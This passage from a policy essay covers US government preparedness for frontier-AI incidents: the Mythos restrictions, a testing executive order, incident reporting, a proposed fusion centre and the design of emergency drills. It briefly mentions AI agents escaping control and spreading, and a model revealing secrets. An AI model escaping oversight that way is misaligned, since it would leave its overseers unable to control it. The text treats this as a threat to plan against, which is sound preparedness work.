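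The restrictions lasted 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to find and address security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*. The order was quick and reversible, and it won commitments the government wanted. But Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the American approach volatile and said it damaged global safety efforts. Allied organisations that had used Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems learned that they could lose such tools overnight.

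### What the executive order changed

President Trump's order on testing came ten days before the shutdown, but it gave officials until 1 August to set up the testing. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), developers who take part give the government access for up to 30 days to models that are especially good at hacking, which the order calls "covered frontier models". A May draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

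The order also addressed some of the weaknesses seen in April. It directed CISA to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. If these arrangements work, CISA should no longer be among the last to receive a model like Mythos.

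The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers can decline to take part, that 30 days may be too short to find every risk, and that the order provides no new money. The Treasury hadn't specifically requested any 2027 funding for the clearinghouse. The Federation of American Scientists adds that the government has published no criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive covered models next.

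The testing process covers only cyber ability, and the order says its testing provisions don't authorise a licensing requirement. American officials are therefore more likely to learn of a dangerous model before its release, but have no agreed next step if the developer wants to release it anyway. After the June shutdown, Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* complained that no rules described how the government could turn such a model off, and the order doesn't supply any.

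### Early warning and exercises

AISI's tests gave warning of Mythos's abilities, but people who don't test AI models may be the first to notice other crises. In four of LawAI's seven scenarios, the first sign comes from outside government: a user posts about secrets that a model revealed, grid operators see odd power flows, cloud companies report strange activity, and a drug company's employee notices unusual orders. These people need a number to call at any hour and a duty officer who can recognise a serious report.

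The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act, described in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages*, would require developers of the most advanced models to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches or safety incidents within seven days. The department would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious ones. Seven days is reasonable for a full report, but an escaped agent could spread far in that time. A short first notice within a day would help more, even if it contained mistakes.

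Trends in test results can warn a government earlier still. AISI had already shortened its estimate of how long models' cyber abilities took to double when Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. AISI didn't know whether this was a new trend or a single jump. A government can prepare for both by deciding in advance how it will respond to each test result. When a model first successfully attacks a defended network in a test, for example, the duty officer might tell regulators that day and ask 20 reservists to stay available for a week.

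Early warning matters most for models whose weights anyone can download. The Commerce Department could restrict Fable because Anthropic controlled it. Lawfare argues that future cases may be harder to handle by improvising, because policymakers may be unable to undo the release of an open model.

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024) made an early case for this kind of planning. It examined how well the US government could detect and respond to AI threats to national security, and considered loss of control over an AI system, theft of a model's weights and misuse of a public model to make biological weapons. In June 2024, more than 50 experts took part in the government's first exercise with companies on AI security incidents, which CISA ran. CISA held a second exercise that September and published a guide to sharing information in January 2025.

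Those were tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an invented incident. They are cheap and good at revealing when two agencies both expect to lead, but they don't test whether a reservist's password works or how long a company takes to hand over its logs. The guide also didn't ensure that CISA got early access to Mythos 15 months later, so exercises should include the officials who control access as well as those who would use it.

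### A fusion centre or an AI Force

A threat fusion centre would combine what companies know about their models with what intelligence agencies know about the people trying to misuse them. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues that the June dispute became a "pickup game", in which both sides made up the rules as they went, because no such channel existed. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has proposed something similar, and other think tanks want the government to share more intelligence with AI companies.

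Hersman worries most about biological misuse. Cyber attacks are common, and defenders already have ways to share information about them. Biological cases are rare, the relevant intelligence is often highly classified, and companies and the government have no established channel for discussing it. She cites a 2025 study in which frontier models outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a knowledge test, though a high score doesn't mean a model can help someone build a weapon.

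The main difficulty is trust, because after June a company might expect the government to switch off its model if it reported a weakness in it. A fusion centre would probably receive more reports if it had no power to punish companies and kept their secrets from rivals. But it would have to pass urgent dangers to agencies that do have such powers, so companies would still take some risk by reporting. Clear rules on when the centre must pass information on would help more than a promise of complete confidentiality.

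In September 2026, Trump promised to create an AI Force while refusing to slow AI development and dismissing fears of superintelligence as a hoax, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force," says he won't allow slowdown* (2026). Graham (2026) reported in *Trump floats creating an 'AI Force'* that he originally compared it to the Space Force, a branch of the armed forces. A new military branch could train and keep its own specialists, but it would take years to build and might have little authority over a civilian company or power grid.

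On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, so the report is due around the start of February 2027.

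The task force's members are senior enough to choose a lead agency and settle disputes in minutes, which a fusion centre can't do. But none of its announced duties involves responding to incidents, and senior politicians can't diagnose a problem in a model. The two would work better together, with a fusion centre supplying the facts and the task force making the decisions. The president could arrange this by naming an official to call the task force together at short notice and a technical team to brief it.

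### How a call-up goes wrong

Some failures give warning signs that officials can look for during a drill or in the first hours of a crisis.

| Failure | Early signs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies compete for the same people | One expert gets several calls; two teams list the same person | One office handles all requests and ranks them |
| Employers refuse to release staff | Managers ask for a day to consult lawyers | Written agreements, with a named substitute for each person |
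| Experts arrive but can't work | They wait for passwords, or for rules on using a model | Accounts and rules issued during exercises |
| Advice arrives too late | Officials announce a decision while tests continue | A first estimate by a fixed hour, with its uncertainty |
| The finding changes as officials pass it on | Departments describe the same result differently | One short agreed text |

LawAI warns that agencies don't share information about whom they are recruiting. Several may want the same few people who know both AI and biology, and each will think its own need is the greatest. The office that handles requests therefore needs the authority to refuse an agency and a rule for choosing between requests, such as sending people where lives are at risk soonest.

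Late advice is harder to prevent, because careful experts want to finish their tests. Someone should ask officials at the start when they must decide, then plan the experts' work to meet that deadline. If a minister will decide at six in the evening whether to switch off the grid's AI, an estimate of 10% to 30% at five is more useful than a firm answer the next morning.

### What a drill can measure

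The most useful single measure is the time from the first call until the team leader first uses something a reservist has found. Arrival is too early an endpoint, because reservists may still be waiting for a login.

Planners should also time each stage of a call-up separately. Suppose it takes two hours to reach a reservist, ten to get the employer's permission, six to check for conflicts of interest, eight for the reservist to travel and log in, and four to read the briefing, for a total of 30 hours. Getting the employer's permission and having lawyers do the conflict check in advance would cut the total to 14 hours, while faster travel could save only a few.

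The targets below are illustrative.

| Measure | How to test it | Possible target |
|---|---|---|
| Members who answer the call | Phone the whole list without warning | 70% within two hours |
| Members whose employers release them | Ask each employer for a real decision | 60% within a day |
| Time from call to useful work | Time it until the team leader uses a finding | 24 hours |
| Time to get logs | Request real logs from a real system's owner | 6 hours |
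| Correct diagnosis | Plant a fault that only the organisers know | The right cause within three days |
| Clear advice | Ask an official to explain the finding after ten minutes' briefing | The official gives both the finding and its uncertainty |

Small drills can give a misleading response rate. If 18 of 30 members answer the phone, the rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 78%. Calling all 180 members of a reserve narrows that range to between about 53% and 67%, and takes little more than an afternoon. Organisers should make some of the calls at night or on a holiday, since the order to Anthropic came late on a Friday.

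The planted fault should sometimes be harmless. A team that always finds an attack in exercises will expect one in a real crisis, and might advise switching off a safe system. Organisers should record false alarms as well as missed faults, and compare the results of teams from different agencies.
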